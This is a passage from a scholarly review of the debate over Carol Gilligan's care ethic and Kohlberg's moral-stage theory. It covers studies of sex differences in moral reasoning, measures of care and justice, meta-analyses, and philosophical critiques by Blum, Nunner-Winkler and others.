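Walker had missed this gap partly because he used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest difference between the percentages of men and women at or below any one point on the scale. By Baumrind's figures, 49 percent of the mothers and 35 percent of the fathers were at stage 4 or below, a gap of nearly 14 points. With groups of this size, the gap must be about 16 points to be significant. The test is also too strict when many people share the same score, as they must on a scale with so few stages. Baumrind again had the better argument. She used the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks everyone and compares the rankings, and found a significant difference (p < 0.01).

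It is less clear whether education explains the sex difference. Fifty-four of the fathers had a doctorate or a medical or law degree, compared with three of the mothers. When Baumrind adjusted the scores for education, the sex difference was no longer significant, as Walker would have expected. But this adjustment assumes that education is equally related to scores in both sexes, and in her sample the correlation was 0.19 for men and only 0.05 for women. The 59 mothers without jobs scored about the same as those with jobs, which counts against Walker's suggestion that life as a housewife lowered women's scores, at least among well-educated women.

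Baumrind next compared men and women at five levels of education. Men scored significantly higher among people with a master's degree or more, women scored significantly higher among people with two years of college or less, and the three groups in between showed no significant difference. Both significant results are weak evidence. The least educated group included only six men. In the most educated group, 54 of the 92 men had doctorates or professional degrees but only three of the 41 women did, so the men were still better educated than the women.

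Baumrind also questioned whether anyone should adjust for education. She saw education as a sign of how far people had absorbed the values of the Western intelligentsia. If Kohlberg's scale favours those values, and society gives men more access to them, then adjusting for education removes the bias under investigation. She was right to prefer unadjusted scores if the question is whether the scale ranks women lower in the real world. But Gilligan's theory was that the scale misjudges women because they think about morality differently, which should lower their scores even when they are as educated as the men. An education effect therefore supports a complaint about class and culture more than it supports hers.

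Baumrind and Walker also disagreed about the older scoring manuals. Walker noted that all but two of the research teams that found significant differences had used early versions. Holstein had scored her data twice, and with the newer method the most common stage rose from 3 to 4 for women and stayed at 4 for men. Baumrind answered that if the old manuals were unreliable, Walker should also discard the studies that had used them and found no difference. Her objection was fair, since Walker did not say how many of the studies that found no difference had used early versions, and some, such as Weisbroth's from 1970, must have.

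But the manuals matter a great deal for Baumrind's own finding. She used the 1971 version, which put more than half of her sample at stage 5 or 6, and the sexes differed in how they were split between stage 4 and those higher stages. Kohlberg's revision changed these upper stages, and scores from the original and revised manuals correlated at only 0.39. Her finding is therefore weak evidence about the revised test, although it is relevant to Gilligan's 1977 critique, which addressed earlier scoring.

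Walker held to his conclusion in a rejoinder in the same volume of *Child Development*. Norma Haan, whose data he had used, also challenged him. According to Gilligan, Haan reported significant sex differences under the new scoring method even after controlling for social class and education. That would be stronger evidence against Walker than Baumrind's results, but Gilligan gave no figures.

Later studies agreed with Walker. Hunter and Pratt (1988), in *What To Teach in Moral Education*, called the matter "not completely resolved", but after controlling for education they found no sex difference in stage in several studies of at least 60 adults each. Wark, in *The Effects of Sex, Sex-role, and Dilemma*, found no sex difference in moral maturity among 110 undergraduates. Walker was therefore right that the scale does not place women a stage below men, and that men and women with similar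 education usually score about the same. But he was too quick to call the adult difference a myth, because men in several adult samples did score somewhat higher, and employment and education did not fully explain why.

### Women's scores on the Defining Issues Test

Results on the Defining Issues Test, which Walker had excluded, were similar. James Rest, who developed the test, found in 1979 that sex differences on it were rarely significant. Stephen Thoma (1986), in *Estimating Gender Differences in the Comprehension and Preference of Moral Issues*, combined 56 samples totaling more than 6,000 people. Women scored slightly higher than men, but sex accounted for less than half of 1 percent of the variation in scores. Age and education together accounted for about 250 times as much.

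These results make it hard to argue that women find principles of justice foreign. People taking the test choose from a list of considerations, so they don't lose points for explaining their reasoning in unusual terms. Women gave the principled considerations at least as much weight as men did. But the scores do not show which considerations women would have raised themselves.

### The debate in *Signs*

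Several of Gilligan's critics wrote for a 1986 forum in *Signs*, an American journal of women's studies, and two of the papers came from psychologists. In one of these, *How Different Is the "Different Voice"?*, Greeno and Maccoby (1986) relied on Walker's review to argue that Gilligan had been "attacking a straw man". They thought it unlikely that women followed a different path, because the sexes reached Kohlberg's stages at similar ages and did not differ in general cognitive development.

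Greeno and Maccoby took Gilligan's other claims about women more seriously. In each of 16 studies that asked people to rate their own empathy, women rated themselves higher than men did. But when researchers secretly watched how people responded to someone in need, women were generally no more likely than men to help. Most of these studies involved strangers, so women might still do more for friends and family, but nobody had yet tested this properly.

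Greeno and Maccoby saw a danger in relying on intuition. Many women recognised themselves in Gilligan's book, but people had long used intuitions about women to limit what women could do. Quoting women could not show whether their views were "distinctively female, or simply human", so Gilligan needed to count how many men and women held them. Greeno and Maccoby also noted that her book's evidence about children's moral reasoning consisted of quotations from two eight-year-olds and two eleven-year-olds.

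Luria (1986), in *A Methodological Critique*, asked how Gilligan had drawn conclusions from her interviews. An interviewer needs rules for deciding which answers count as caring and which as abstract, so that someone else can sort them the same way. Gilligan's book contained no such rules. It also did not explain why answers from Harvard students and women considering abortion could be treated as evidence about the same two voices, when the interviews had covered different questions. Luria did not object to using such material to form a hypothesis, but Gilligan seemed to offer it as proof.

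Luria also drew on a doctoral thesis by Betsy Speicher-Dubin. Researchers often assigned a married woman to her husband's social class. Speicher-Dubin used the woman's own education and work history instead, and the sex differences disappeared. In long-running research in Oakland, California, women scored slightly higher than men. Her method is a better test of Walker's explanation, because a lawyer's wife may have had little of her husband's education or responsibility. However, her result fits poorly with Baumrind's finding that mothers' scores had little to do with their own schooling or jobs.

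Gilligan (1986), in *Reply to Critics*, answered that the evidence on scores "completely" missed her point. She had twice reported finding no sex differences on Kohlberg's measure. She was interested in whether people see a moral problem as one of justice or care, and a woman who can reason well about justice may still not choose to start there. Gilligan described her argument as interpretive, not statistical, so she needed only one example to show that psychologists had overlooked a voice.

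Gilligan returned to Jake and Amy, who had answered the Heinz dilemma again at fifteen. Both now used justice and care, though in a different order. Amy could solve the problem in terms of justice, and her score rose a full stage. Jake, who had once compared the dilemma to a maths problem, first said that anyone who disagreed with him had "the wrong set of priorities", but then began to consider how the circumstances and feelings of the two men in the dilemma might explain their actions. His score did not rise. Kohlberg could reply that a score for justice reasoning should not rise unless the person's justice reasoning improves. But if the same scale is used to measure moral development as a whole, as Kohlberg's long was, Jake's score leaves out a change that most people would call an improvement.

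Gilligan is right in her central point that two groups can score equally on a test that leaves out something important, and Kohlberg had admitted that his test did. But in her reply she gave up more of her earlier argument than she acknowledged. Her book had suggested that women's way of seeing moral problems might explain their "failure to develop within the constraints of Kohlberg's system". If equally educated men and women score about the same, there is no such failure to explain.

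The equal scores also pose a problem for her theory. If women talk about care more than men do, and raters score that talk at stage 3, then women should score lower. They mostly do not, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong for Kohlberg's interview. Perhaps his dilemmas lead nearly everyone to talk about justice. Flanagan and Jackson cite work by Gilligan and Grant Wiggins in which dilemmas such as Heinz's drew the most justice answers from both sexes. The revised manual may also have stopped raters from marking care down. Anne Colby, its senior author, said that the revision should end the underrating of answers about relationships and love, and Luria noted that Kohlberg's group had published examples of caring answers at every stage. Either explanation would weaken the charge that the interview underrated women, without showing that it measures how well people reason about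 care.

Gilligan also used Baumrind's data to argue that a low score may reflect a different perspective. She wrote that the most educated women in that sample were less likely than other women or men to reach the postconventional stages, because they framed fewer problems in terms of abstract principles. Baumrind's published figures support only part of this. Those women did score lower than the most educated men, but their median was stage 5, at least as high as that of every other group of women. Baumrind thought these women preferred more concrete thinking, but she had measured their stages, not how they framed problems.

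Hunter and Pratt found better evidence that men and women with equal scores can still reason differently. They looked at the kinds of reasons people gave as well as their stage. Among adults who used some principled reasoning, women appealed to fairness less often than men and more often to what Kohlberg called perfectionist considerations, which include helping others to improve themselves. When women at the higher stages could ask for more information about a dilemma, they wanted to know what would happen to the people involved. Men and lower-stage women showed this pattern less clearly. But the perfectionist category is a rough measure of care, because it also covers the wish to improve oneself.

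## Measuring care and justice directly, and the size of the gender difference, 1983 to 2015

Hunter and Pratt had to look for care in a category Kohlberg had devised for something else. To test Gilligan's claims properly, researchers needed measures designed for care. Some measures counted how often people mentioned care and justice when discussing a moral problem, while others graded how well people reasoned about care. The two kinds of measure can give different results, because a person can mention care often and still reason about it poorly.

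### Coding what people say

Nona Lyons, a colleague of Gilligan's, devised the first scheme for counting justice and care statements. Her 1983 paper, *Two Perspectives*, set out one group of coding rules for how people describe themselves in relation to others and another for the considerations they use in moral decisions. To apply the second group, a coder reads an interview about a moral conflict, picks out each statement that bears on the decision, and labels it justice or care. Statements about rules, obligations, fairness or principle count as justice, while those about other people's welfare, the survival of a relationship or the particular circumstances count as care. The more frequent label is the person's predominant orientation.

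Lyons wanted to capture more than the words people used. A chart of her categories from Mitchell Hamline (2026), an American law school, describes the morality of care as responding to others "in their own terms". Someone whose friend has just lost a job could ask "How would I want to be treated in my friend's place?", which fits the justice orientation, or "What does this particular friend need?", which fits care.

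Lyons interviewed 32 people aged 8 to 60. According to Rothbart, Hanley and Albert's *Gender Differences in Moral Reasoning* (1986), the females reasoned mostly in terms of care and the males mostly in terms of justice. Thirty-six percent of the males never mentioned care, and 37 percent of the females never mentioned justice. The difference is striking, but each percentage represents only about half a dozen people. Lyons also mixed children with adults and chose only people of high intelligence, education and social class.

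Gilligan and Jane Attanucci found more overlap in *Two Moral Orientations* (1988). In a passage quoted in *The Wonder of Interpersonal Relationships VIc*, an essay about her work, Gilligan recalled that half of the male medical students they studied used only justice and half used both justice and care. A third of the women used only justice, but the people who relied mainly on care were nearly all women. Sochting (1991), in *Are Moral Reasoning, Sex Role Orientation and Prosocial Behaviour Linked?*, quotes their remark that without the women in the study, "the focus on care would virtually disappear".

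Even in Gilligan's own data, many men brought care into their reasoning and many women did not. Sources disagree about which dilemmas the students answered. Gilligan remembered them answering Kohlberg's hypothetical dilemmas, but Wark lists the study among those that used real-life ones. The difference matters because later studies showed that Kohlberg's dilemmas draw far fewer answers about care than real-life ones do.

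Coders can apply Lyons's scheme fairly consistently. Two coders who worked independently on five of Rothbart's interviews agreed 83 percent of the time, though with only two labels some of that agreement would arise by chance. Researchers had more trouble deciding what to count as care. Rothbart and colleagues counted references to a person's own wants and feelings as care, because they treated them as care for oneself, while Wark classified conflicts about concern for oneself under justice. Gilligan's highest level includes care for oneself, but a person who would do whatever they felt like is closer to Kohlberg's stage 2.

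### Grading how well people care

Lyons's coding cannot test Gilligan's claim that care develops through levels, because it scores a thoughtful statement about care the same as a shallow one. Eva Skoe built the Ethic of Care Interview to test that claim in her 1987 doctoral thesis at Simon Fraser University. Participants discuss a moral conflict from their own lives and three set stories. In the stories, Lisa is pregnant by a married man; Betty is unhappy with her husband and attracted to someone else; and Kristine enjoys living alone, but her lonely mother wants to move in. Men receive versions with male characters.

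The scores follow Gilligan's three levels and two transitions. An answer scores 1 if it is self-oriented, 2 if it is self-sacrificing, and 3 if it balances one's own needs with other people's. Answers in transition between levels score 1.5 or 2.5. In *When I Read Carol Gilligan's In a Different Voice*, Skoe describes the sequence as "a progressively more sophisticated understanding of human interconnection".

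Like Kohlberg, Skoe scored people's reasons and largely ignored their choices. Scorers using her manual note whose needs a person considers and why. A woman may say that Kristine should take her mother in only because the mother would otherwise make a scene and damage her daughter's reputation. That reason scores at level 1, and so does "Tell her mother to go home" from someone who thinks only of Kristine's privacy. A typical answer at level 1.5 lets the mother stay for a couple of weeks because one can't very well turn her away, but shows little interest in how she feels.

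Raters agree closely on these scores. When a second rater scored 20 of Sochting's 90 interviews, the two raters' total scores correlated at 0.97, and they agreed on which of the three main levels each person was at. Some evidence also suggests that the interview measures development. In *Ethic of Care, Justice, Identity, and Gender* (1994), a study of high school and college students, scores were related to age, how far students had formed an identity, and their scores on Kohlberg's interview. But the link with age does not show that each person passes through the levels in order, and the link with Kohlberg's scores means that the two interviews partly measure the same ability.

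Women had no advantage on the Ethic of Care Interview when Sochting gave it to 45 female and 45 male students. Fourteen women and 17 men reached the top level, and 22 women and 18 men were at the bottom level. The way Sochting chose the participants makes this result weaker evidence about men and women in general. Sochting first gave a personality questionnaire to a larger group, then picked equal numbers of men and women who described themselves as having mostly traits typical of men, mostly traits typical of women, or both. Only 12 of an initial group of 82 men described themselves as having mostly traits typical of women. If women reason more about care because they more often see themselves as gentle and helpful, choosing participants this way would have removed the difference.

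Students who reasoned well about care were no more helpful than those who scored low. Before the interview, Sochting asked each student to help another researcher by phoning 15 people. Twenty of the 31 students at the top level declined, as did 21 of the 40 at the bottom level. Seventeen women but only six men offered to make all the calls themselves, although the women in this group did not score higher on care. Students had heard that there might be more volunteers than the researcher needed, so some may have declined for good reasons.

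### Questionnaires

Interviews take a long time to transcribe and code, so several psychologists wrote questionnaires about care and justice. Di Martino, Di Napoli and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Care and Justice Moral Orientation*, compared four of them and found that most had been poorly tested. One asks adults to imagine they have a child aged 8 to 10 with a moral problem, and its developers had tried it on only 99 graduate students. Another, the Moral Justification Scale, uses six short stories, and its developers tested it on 100 people.

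Di Martino and colleagues preferred the Measure of Moral Orientation, which Debora Liddell designed for college students. In one of its stories, a student's parents are divorcing and each wants the student home for the holidays. People rate how much they agree with statements about the story. Agreeing with "I have the right to spend time with whomever I want" expresses justice, while agreeing with a statement about wanting to make everyone happy and hurt nobody expresses care. The second version has seven stories and 52 statements, with half the statements for each orientation.

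One test of such a scale is whether people answer its statements consistently. Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of this consistency, approaches 1 when people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with the others. Among 169 students, the second version of Liddell's measure reached 0.90 for care and 0.89 for justice. The Moral Justification Scale reached 0.75 for care and 0.64 for justice. When people took it again about two weeks later, their first and second scores correlated at 0.61 for care and 0.69 for justice, so many people's scores must have changed noticeably.

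Liddell's measure worked less well in Italy. Di Martino and colleagues gave a translation to 683 students in Naples, and had to drop 15 statements and then several whole stories before the answers fitted the intended pattern. Students struggled with statements such as one that called a situation a matter of conflicting rights, which someone who puts care first could also agree with.

Questionnaires let people rate both care and justice highly. Lyons's method makes this harder to see because it labels each statement as one or the other. But agreeing with a ready-made statement about care is easier than thinking of it oneself, and Gilligan's claim was mainly about what people notice without help.

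### The same people, different dilemmas

Whatever the measure, how much people talk about care depends heavily on the problem they are discussing. Rothbart and colleagues showed this by interviewing 25 women and 25 men, all students at the University of Oregon, about three dilemmas: the Heinz dilemma, how a person should make decisions about physical intimacy, and a moral dilemma from the student's own life. Coders who did not know the student's sex labelled each statement as care, justice or both.

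| Dilemma | Justice share of women's statements | Justice share of men's statements | Women using mainly justice | Men using mainly justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz | 65% | 70% | 16 of 22 | 22 of 24 |
| Physical intimacy | 35% | 38% | 4 of 25 | 6 of 24 |
| Student's own | 41% | 54% | 7 of 25 | 13 of 23 |

The last two columns leave out students who used both orientations equally. The share of justice statements was about 30 percentage points lower on the intimacy dilemma than on the Heinz dilemma for both women and men. Women and men differed by 3 to 13 points on any one dilemma.

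The size of the sex difference depended on how Rothbart and colleagues analysed the answers. They first classified each student by predominant orientation over the whole interview, as Lyons had done. Fourteen of 23 men and five of 23 women were mainly justice-oriented, a significant difference. When they compared the average share of justice statements, the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). Classification can make a modest gap look large when the group averages fall on either side of the cutoff. On their own dilemmas, men averaged 54 percent justice and women 41 percent, so a cutoff of 50 percent put most men on one side and most women on the other.

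Even so, the gap on the students' own dilemmas was about 0.7 of a standard deviation, much larger than on the other two dilemmas, though a study of 50 people is too small to show that the sex difference varies from one dilemma to another. The students also mixed the orientations more than Lyons's interviewees had. Only 4 percent relied on a single orientation for any one question, and nobody did so throughout the interview. Giving some statements both labels may have contributed to the mixing.

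When people choose their own dilemmas, women might show more care because they think differently about the same problems or because they describe different problems. Lawrence Walker, whose review had found few sex differences in Kohlberg's stages, studied this with de Vries and Trevethan in 1987. Wark reports that women gave more care-oriented answers than men on only two of the nine Kohlberg dilemmas they used. On real-life dilemmas, women used more care than men only among the adults, who were middle-aged parents. The women were more likely than the men to describe personal dilemmas, which involved someone they were close to, rather than impersonal ones. When Walker and his colleagues compared dilemmas with the same content, the sex difference disappeared.

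Wark gave her 110 students less freedom to choose by having each answer two of Kohlberg's dilemmas and describe one impersonal and one personal conflict, in random order. She scored every judgment from 0 (justice) to 100 (care) and averaged the results. On Kohlberg's dilemmas, about 80 percent of both sexes reasoned mainly about justice and 4 percent mainly about care. On the personal conflicts, 68 percent of the women and 28 percent of the men reasoned mainly about care.

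Wark's results support the suggestion that women scored about as high as men on Kohlberg's interview because his dilemmas lead nearly everyone to talk about justice. Women who talked more about care in response to Kohlberg's dilemmas scored no lower than other women, but men who did so tended to score lower than other men (the correlation between care and moral maturity was −0.56). On the personal conflicts, both women and men who talked more about care tended to score higher.

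A person's orientation also did not carry over reliably from one problem to another. Students' care scores on Kohlberg's dilemmas barely correlated with their scores on their own personal conflicts (0.08). The correlation between their impersonal and personal conflicts was higher, at 0.43, but low enough that the problem could still matter a good deal. Researchers therefore cannot predict how someone will reason about a quarrel with a friend from their answer to the Heinz dilemma alone.

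Even within the personal conflicts, more women described problems that were themselves about care, such as whether to interfere in a friend's bad relationship or which of two feuding relatives to side with. More men described problems in which care conflicted with a rule, such as whether to report a friend for shoplifting. Once Wark took the kind of conflict into account, men and women no longer differed in how much they reasoned in terms of care.

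This comparison may be circular, because Wark judged both the kind of conflict and the amount of care from the same written account. If two people each had a friend who cheated in an exam, one might describe it as a problem of honesty and the other as a worry about the friend. Wark would then have placed them in different categories, and comparing people only within each category would hide a real difference in how they saw the situation.

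Wark's second study partly addresses this worry. She gave 30 men and 30 women the same written conflicts and asked what was at stake. Men and women did not differ in how much they saw the conflicts as matters of care or justice, how often they had experienced such conflicts, how willing they were to discuss them, or how much they considered them moral problems. Women did rate one of the care conflicts as more significant than men did. These results make it less likely that men and women see the same problem very differently, but they do not fully explain why the women in the first study wrote about care more often.

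People may therefore reason differently only because they face different problems. Suppose men and women both use care reasoning 70 percent of the time on problems about relationships and 30 percent of the time on all others. If relationships make up 60 percent of the problems women face and 40 percent of those men face, women will average 54 percent care reasoning and men 46 percent. A researcher who asked people about problems in their own lives would find a sex difference, even though men and women reason the same way about the same kind of problem.

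A person's position within a relationship may matter in the same way. Sochting describes an argument by the psychologist Rachel Hare-Mustin that the less powerful party tends to appeal to care and the more powerful one to rules. A mother, for example, insists on rules with her child, while the child asks for care. If this is right, the same woman could appeal to care with her husband and to rules with her son.

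Gilligan could reply that the problems people bring up are part of their moral outlook. A woman who notices that a friend is lonely and treats it as a moral matter shows care before she starts to reason about it. This reply is reasonable, and tests with fixed dilemmas miss this kind of attention. But it places the gender difference in what people notice or have to deal with rather than in how they reason, and women could have more problems of this kind because they do more of the work of looking after others.

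### Jaffee and Hyde's meta-analysis

Individual studies continued to disagree. Donenberg and Hoffman, for example, tested 69 children and adolescents in 1988 and found that girls emphasised care more than justice, while boys emphasised both equally. Other researchers found no sex difference, or found one only on certain dilemmas. A meta-analysis can combine such results by expressing each study's finding on a common scale. Jaffee and Hyde (2000), in *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation*, did this for care and justice, using the effect size d:

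d = (men's average − women's average) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individuals of the same sex vary around their average, so d compares the gap between the sexes with the variation within each. Jaffee and Hyde found that women used care reasoning more (d = −0.28) and men used justice reasoning more (d = 0.19). By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

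If scores in both sexes follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread, the care difference (d = 0.28) means that the two distributions overlap by about 89 percent. A randomly chosen woman would score higher on care than a randomly chosen man 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. For justice, the overlap is about 92 percent, and a randomly chosen man would score higher than a randomly chosen woman 55 percent of the time. With equal numbers of men and women, sex would account for about 2 percent of the variation in care scores and 1 percent in justice scores.

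A small average difference can look larger among people with extreme scores. If a tenth of men scored above some high mark on care, about 16 percent of women would, so women would make up about six in ten of the people above it. Gilligan and Attanucci found a much larger majority, with women making up nearly everyone who focused on care. Their result was probably unusual, or due to the people and dilemmas they chose.

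Jaffee and Hyde also looked for moderators, features of a study that might make the sex difference larger or smaller, such as the participants' age or the kind of dilemma. Together, the moderators they examined explained 16 percent of the variation between studies in effect sizes for care and 17 percent for justice. Some of the remaining variation must be chance, since small studies produce erratic results, but with so much unexplained, no one has a full account of when the sex difference appears.

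Random error in a measure increases the spread of scores and so makes d smaller, which could hide a larger true difference. Dividing d by the square root of the measure's reliability corrects for this. If every study had used a care measure with a reliability of only 0.61, the Moral Justification Scale's reliability over two weeks, the true difference would still be only 0.28/√0.61, or about 0.36. Correcting for random error alone therefore does not make the difference large enough to support the idea of two separate moralities for men and women.

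The choice of dilemma is a more serious concern. Studies that relied on problems like Heinz's had little chance of finding a difference in care, because hardly anyone reasons mainly about care on them. Wark's students differed far more on their own personal conflicts, where the women averaged 69 percent care and the men 39 percent. An overall average of 0.28 could combine almost no difference on some problems with a substantial one on others. But if the larger difference comes mostly from the two sexes describing different problems, as Wark and Walker found, it gives little support to the view that men and women reason differently.

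Jaffee and Hyde reasonably concluded that their results "do not offer strong support" for the claim that women predominantly use care and men predominantly use justice. Anyone who guessed a person's orientation from their sex would be wrong nearly as often as right. Lavell's *The Effects of Gender and Maturation on Moral Reasoning Orientation* (2002), a study of 380 adults aged 23 to 85, similarly found that gender mattered less than earlier researchers had supposed. It also found that older and younger adults differed in their orientation.

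Small sex differences do not refute Gilligan's claim that care is a distinct way of seeing moral problems, or her complaint that Kohlberg's test left it out. Women did use care somewhat more on average, which counts against the view that men and women do not differ at all. An effect size cannot show whether this difference comes from upbringing, from the problems women have to deal with, or from something else.

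### Noticing a problem and choosing a victim

Two later meta-analyses examined parts of moral thinking that neither Kohlberg's interview nor Lyons's coding measures. The first, *Gender Differences in Moral Sensitivity* (2011), covered the ability to notice that a situation raises a moral issue and to see how one's actions could affect the people in it. James Rest treated this ability as logically prior to moral judgment, since a person cannot reason about a problem they have not noticed. The meta-analysis combined 19 studies and found that women scored an average of 0.25 standard deviations higher. The difference did not depend on participants' education level, the test, or the form of publication.

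The gender difference in moral sensitivity is about as large as the difference in care. Lyons coded the reasons of interviewees who had already identified a moral conflict, whereas sensitivity tests measure whether people notice the issue at all. That is closer to what Gilligan meant when she said that some people see a need where others see nothing to decide. Women's advantage of 0.25 standard deviations still leaves about 90 percent overlap between men's and women's scores, so many men notice more than most women do.

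The second meta-analysis, by Rebecca Friesdorf, Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski, examined sacrificial dilemmas, in which people decide whether to harm one person to save several. *Meta-analysis provides new insights on gender differences in responses to moral dilemmas* (Levesque, 2015) reported that the meta-analysis covered 40 studies with 6,100 participants. Men were more willing than women to accept the sacrifice, by about half a standard deviation. The researchers compared dilemmas in which the harm produces the better outcome with dilemmas in which it does not, to separate reluctance to cause harm from concern for the best overall result. Women were clearly more reluctant to cause harm, while men were only slightly more concerned with outcomes.

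That is roughly twice the difference Jaffee and Hyde found for care, but it is hard to interpret in Gilligan's terms. Sacrificial dilemmas measure what people would accept, and two people can refuse the sacrifice for different reasons. A woman who will not kill one man to save five may be unable to bear hurting him, which sounds like care. Or she may think he has a right to life that saving any number of others cannot override, the kind of reasoning Kohlberg placed near the top of his scale.

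## Whether care is a separate kind of moral reasoning, and whose

Two people who refuse a sacrifice, one out of care and the other out of respect for rights, may be using two kinds of moral reasoning, or one kind with different emphases. Counting how often people give each reason cannot settle which, so in the 1980s philosophers argued about it directly. Historians and social scientists asked another question the averages had left open: if some people do reason more about care, is that because they are women or because of something else in their lives?

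### Blum's case against impartialism

In *Gilligan and Kohlberg* (1988), the philosopher Lawrence Blum defended care as a separate part of morality. He argued against impartialism, the view that people make moral judgments only when they take a standpoint that favours nobody and apply principles that hold for everyone. Followers of Kant and most utilitarians share this view, and Kohlberg built it into his upper stages.

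An impartialist can accept everything Gilligan's interviewees said and still deny that care is a separate kind of moral reasoning. On this view, a mother who looks after her son is following a principle that applies to every parent, such as "Protect your children from harm". Her love for him may matter a great deal to her, but it adds nothing to the morality of what she does.

Blum replied that people need more than a principle to act on it. Suppose two adults are watching children in a park. Both believe in protecting children from harm, but only one notices that a game has become so rough that a child may get hurt. The other does nothing, because he doesn't see that the principle applies.

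Someone who knows that a moral principle applies may still not know what to do. A father whose daughter has hit her younger brother has to work out whether stepping in would stop the two from settling things themselves, and whether punishing her would confirm her complaint that he favours the boy. He needs to know these two children to answer those questions, because a rule about protecting children doesn't contain the answers. Blum thought that this kind of knowledge depends on caring about the children.

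These examples show that principles are not enough, but they don't show that the missing element was care, because justice requires sensitivity too. A manager can believe in equal pay and never notice that one employee earns less than another for the same work. If people need sensitivity to recognise unfairness as well as distress, sensitivity does not distinguish care from justice.

Blum had a better argument, based on what people want from their friends. They want a friend's help to express affection, so help given purely out of duty lacks part of what they want. Blum also considered impartialists who let people act on any desire that breaks no duty. They would permit both compassion for a friend and a craving for ice cream, but compassion clearly matters more. To explain why, impartialists must either derive its value from an impartial principle, such as respect for persons, or admit that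 care has moral value of its own.

Perhaps the best impartialist reply is to separate how people should think from what justifies their thinking that way. An impartial person can see that children do better with parents who love them than with parents who consult principles, and can therefore approve of acting directly from love. Blum rejected this view too, but he pointed out that it conflicts with little of what Gilligan claimed, since it lets care play as large a part in a mature life as justice does, and sometimes outweigh it.

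Blum found at least five replies to Gilligan in Kohlberg's writings, not all of them compatible. Kohlberg sometimes treated care as a personal matter outside morality, and at other times as a lesser form of morality or as something that merges with justice at the highest stage. His claim that justice limits care is sounder, but most of what a father does for his daughter raises no question of fairness. So even if justice takes priority whenever the two conflict, it can guide less of the father's life than care does.

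### Whether one person can hold both

In papers from 1986 and 1987, Gilligan described the separation in psychological terms, comparing justice and care to the two readings of an ambiguous figure, such as the drawing that looks like either a vase or two faces. The viewer sees only one picture at a time. She suggested that people can likewise see any moral problem in terms of justice or of care, and in one paper she called the two perspectives "fundamentally incompatible".

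Flanagan and Jackson thought the comparison was partly right. Some people have trouble seeing one of the two readings, and most favour one. In a study by a member of Gilligan's group, teenagers could switch when asked whether there was another way to think about a problem, though all still believed their preferred way gave the better answer.

The comparison with the vase-and-faces picture fails because moral thinking takes time. A viewer cannot see the vase and the faces at once, but someone with a moral problem can go back and forth for days and then decide based on everything they have considered. Heinz can reason that he should steal the drug both because the sick woman is his wife and because anyone's life matters more than a druggist's extra profit.

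Flanagan and Jackson also doubted that both readings suit every problem equally well. A government could treat a foreign loan as a matter of love between nations, and a mother could treat every kindness to her child as payment of a debt, but people who thought this way would probably make the world worse. This is a reason to teach children when each kind of thinking is appropriate.

Gilligan's best reply was that two ways of thinking can be logically compatible and still be hard for one person to combine. She traced both to early childhood. Small children are weaker than their parents, so they come to want fairness and independence. They are also attached to their parents, and so learn compassion and love. Gilligan followed the sociologist Nancy Chodorow in arguing that a boy has to shift his identification from his mother to his father, while a girl can go on identifying with her mother.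 Boys would then grow up more concerned with separateness and girls with connection.

This could explain why people lean toward one way of thinking, but gives little reason to think they cannot use both. Flanagan and Jackson pointed out that children have the two kinds of experience together, often with the same parent. In Rothbart's study, no student relied on a single orientation for a whole interview, which also counts against the idea that each way of thinking blocks out the other.

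Flanagan and Jackson suspected that two orientations were too few. Courage and moderation fit neither justice nor care, and both orientations probably consist of many smaller dispositions that a person can have in different combinations. They also wanted Gilligan to say more about bad care, as when two friends attend to each other's needs while helping each other do something corrupt.

### One morality with two kinds of duty

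The German sociologist Gertrud Nunner-Winkler (1984), in *Two Moralities?*, argued that Gilligan had found two kinds of duty within a single morality, a distinction she took from Kant. A perfect duty forbids something, such as killing or cheating, and everyone can normally keep it all the time by not doing the forbidden thing. An imperfect duty requires people to do good, for example by helping those in need. Nobody can help everyone, so people have to judge for themselves whom to help and how much.

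When the woman asked Gilligan whether she should buy shoes while others had none, she was wondering how far an imperfect duty goes. The man who wanted people to leave each other's rights alone was describing perfect duties. Most people accept both kinds of duty, and on this view men and women differ at most in which they stress. Nunner-Winkler suggested that women might feel more bound to help because they spend more of their lives among relatives, friends and neighbours. In such relationships people may ask for almost any kind of help, and anyone who refuses has to justify refusing. At work, the person asking usually has to show that they are entitled to help.

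Nunner-Winkler also denied that attention to circumstances is unique to care. Once a rule has exceptions, people must look at the circumstances to see whether one applies. Someone who agrees with Kant that one may not lie even to a murderer to save a friend needs few details about the case, but hardly anyone holds that view. Kohlberg himself thought that Heinz should break a perfect duty (not to steal) to fulfil an imperfect one (to save a life), a position Nunner-Winkler ironically called "radical female".

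She tested her reading on interviews that she and Rainer Doebert had conducted with 98 people aged 16 to 22 for another study. One dilemma concerned a doctor whose incurably ill patient, in unbearable pain, asks for a fatal dose of morphine. If women feel more bound by the duty to relieve suffering, more women than men should want the doctor to agree, but 24 women and 30 men did. When asked about a dispute with an aunt and uncle over going out on a stormy night, 12 women and 14 men took the circumstances into account. These results count only slightly against Gilligan, because the study was not designed to test her theory and hypothetical dilemmas often hide differences that appear when people describe dilemmas of their own.

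Kant's distinction between perfect and imperfect duties fits charity towards strangers better than it fits family life. An imperfect duty leaves people some freedom to choose whom they help, but a father who feeds a neighbour's child while his own goes hungry has failed someone with a particular claim on him. Nunner-Winkler could add special duties to parents, children and friends, but that would restore, under another name, much of what Gilligan meant by care.

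Nunner-Winkler's other objection was that some of Gilligan's evidence did not concern morality. In one of Gilligan's examples, a girl and a boy, both six, each want to play a different game from the one a friend wants. The girl suggests playing one game and then the other, while the boy says that he and his friend would each do what they wanted. Nunner-Winkler thought this might only show that the girl cared more about company and the boy about the game. She read the abortion interviews similarly, because the women talked so much about jobs, independence and the kind of life they wanted.

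She was probably right about the six-year-olds. Her reading of the abortion interviews is less convincing, because many of the women were also asking whom they would hurt and what they owed to a lover, a family or a possible child. Treating those questions as choices about lifestyle assumes the narrow definition of morality that Gilligan was disputing.

### Fairness in close relationships

Marilyn Friedman (1987), in *Beyond Caring*, argued that people in close relationships need justice as much as strangers do. A couple can share work, money and attention unfairly. A wife who does nearly all the caregiving and gets little back has a complaint about justice, even if she and her husband love each other. Intimacy also makes people vulnerable to violence and abuse at home. Telling victims to think only about preserving the relationship would make things worse.

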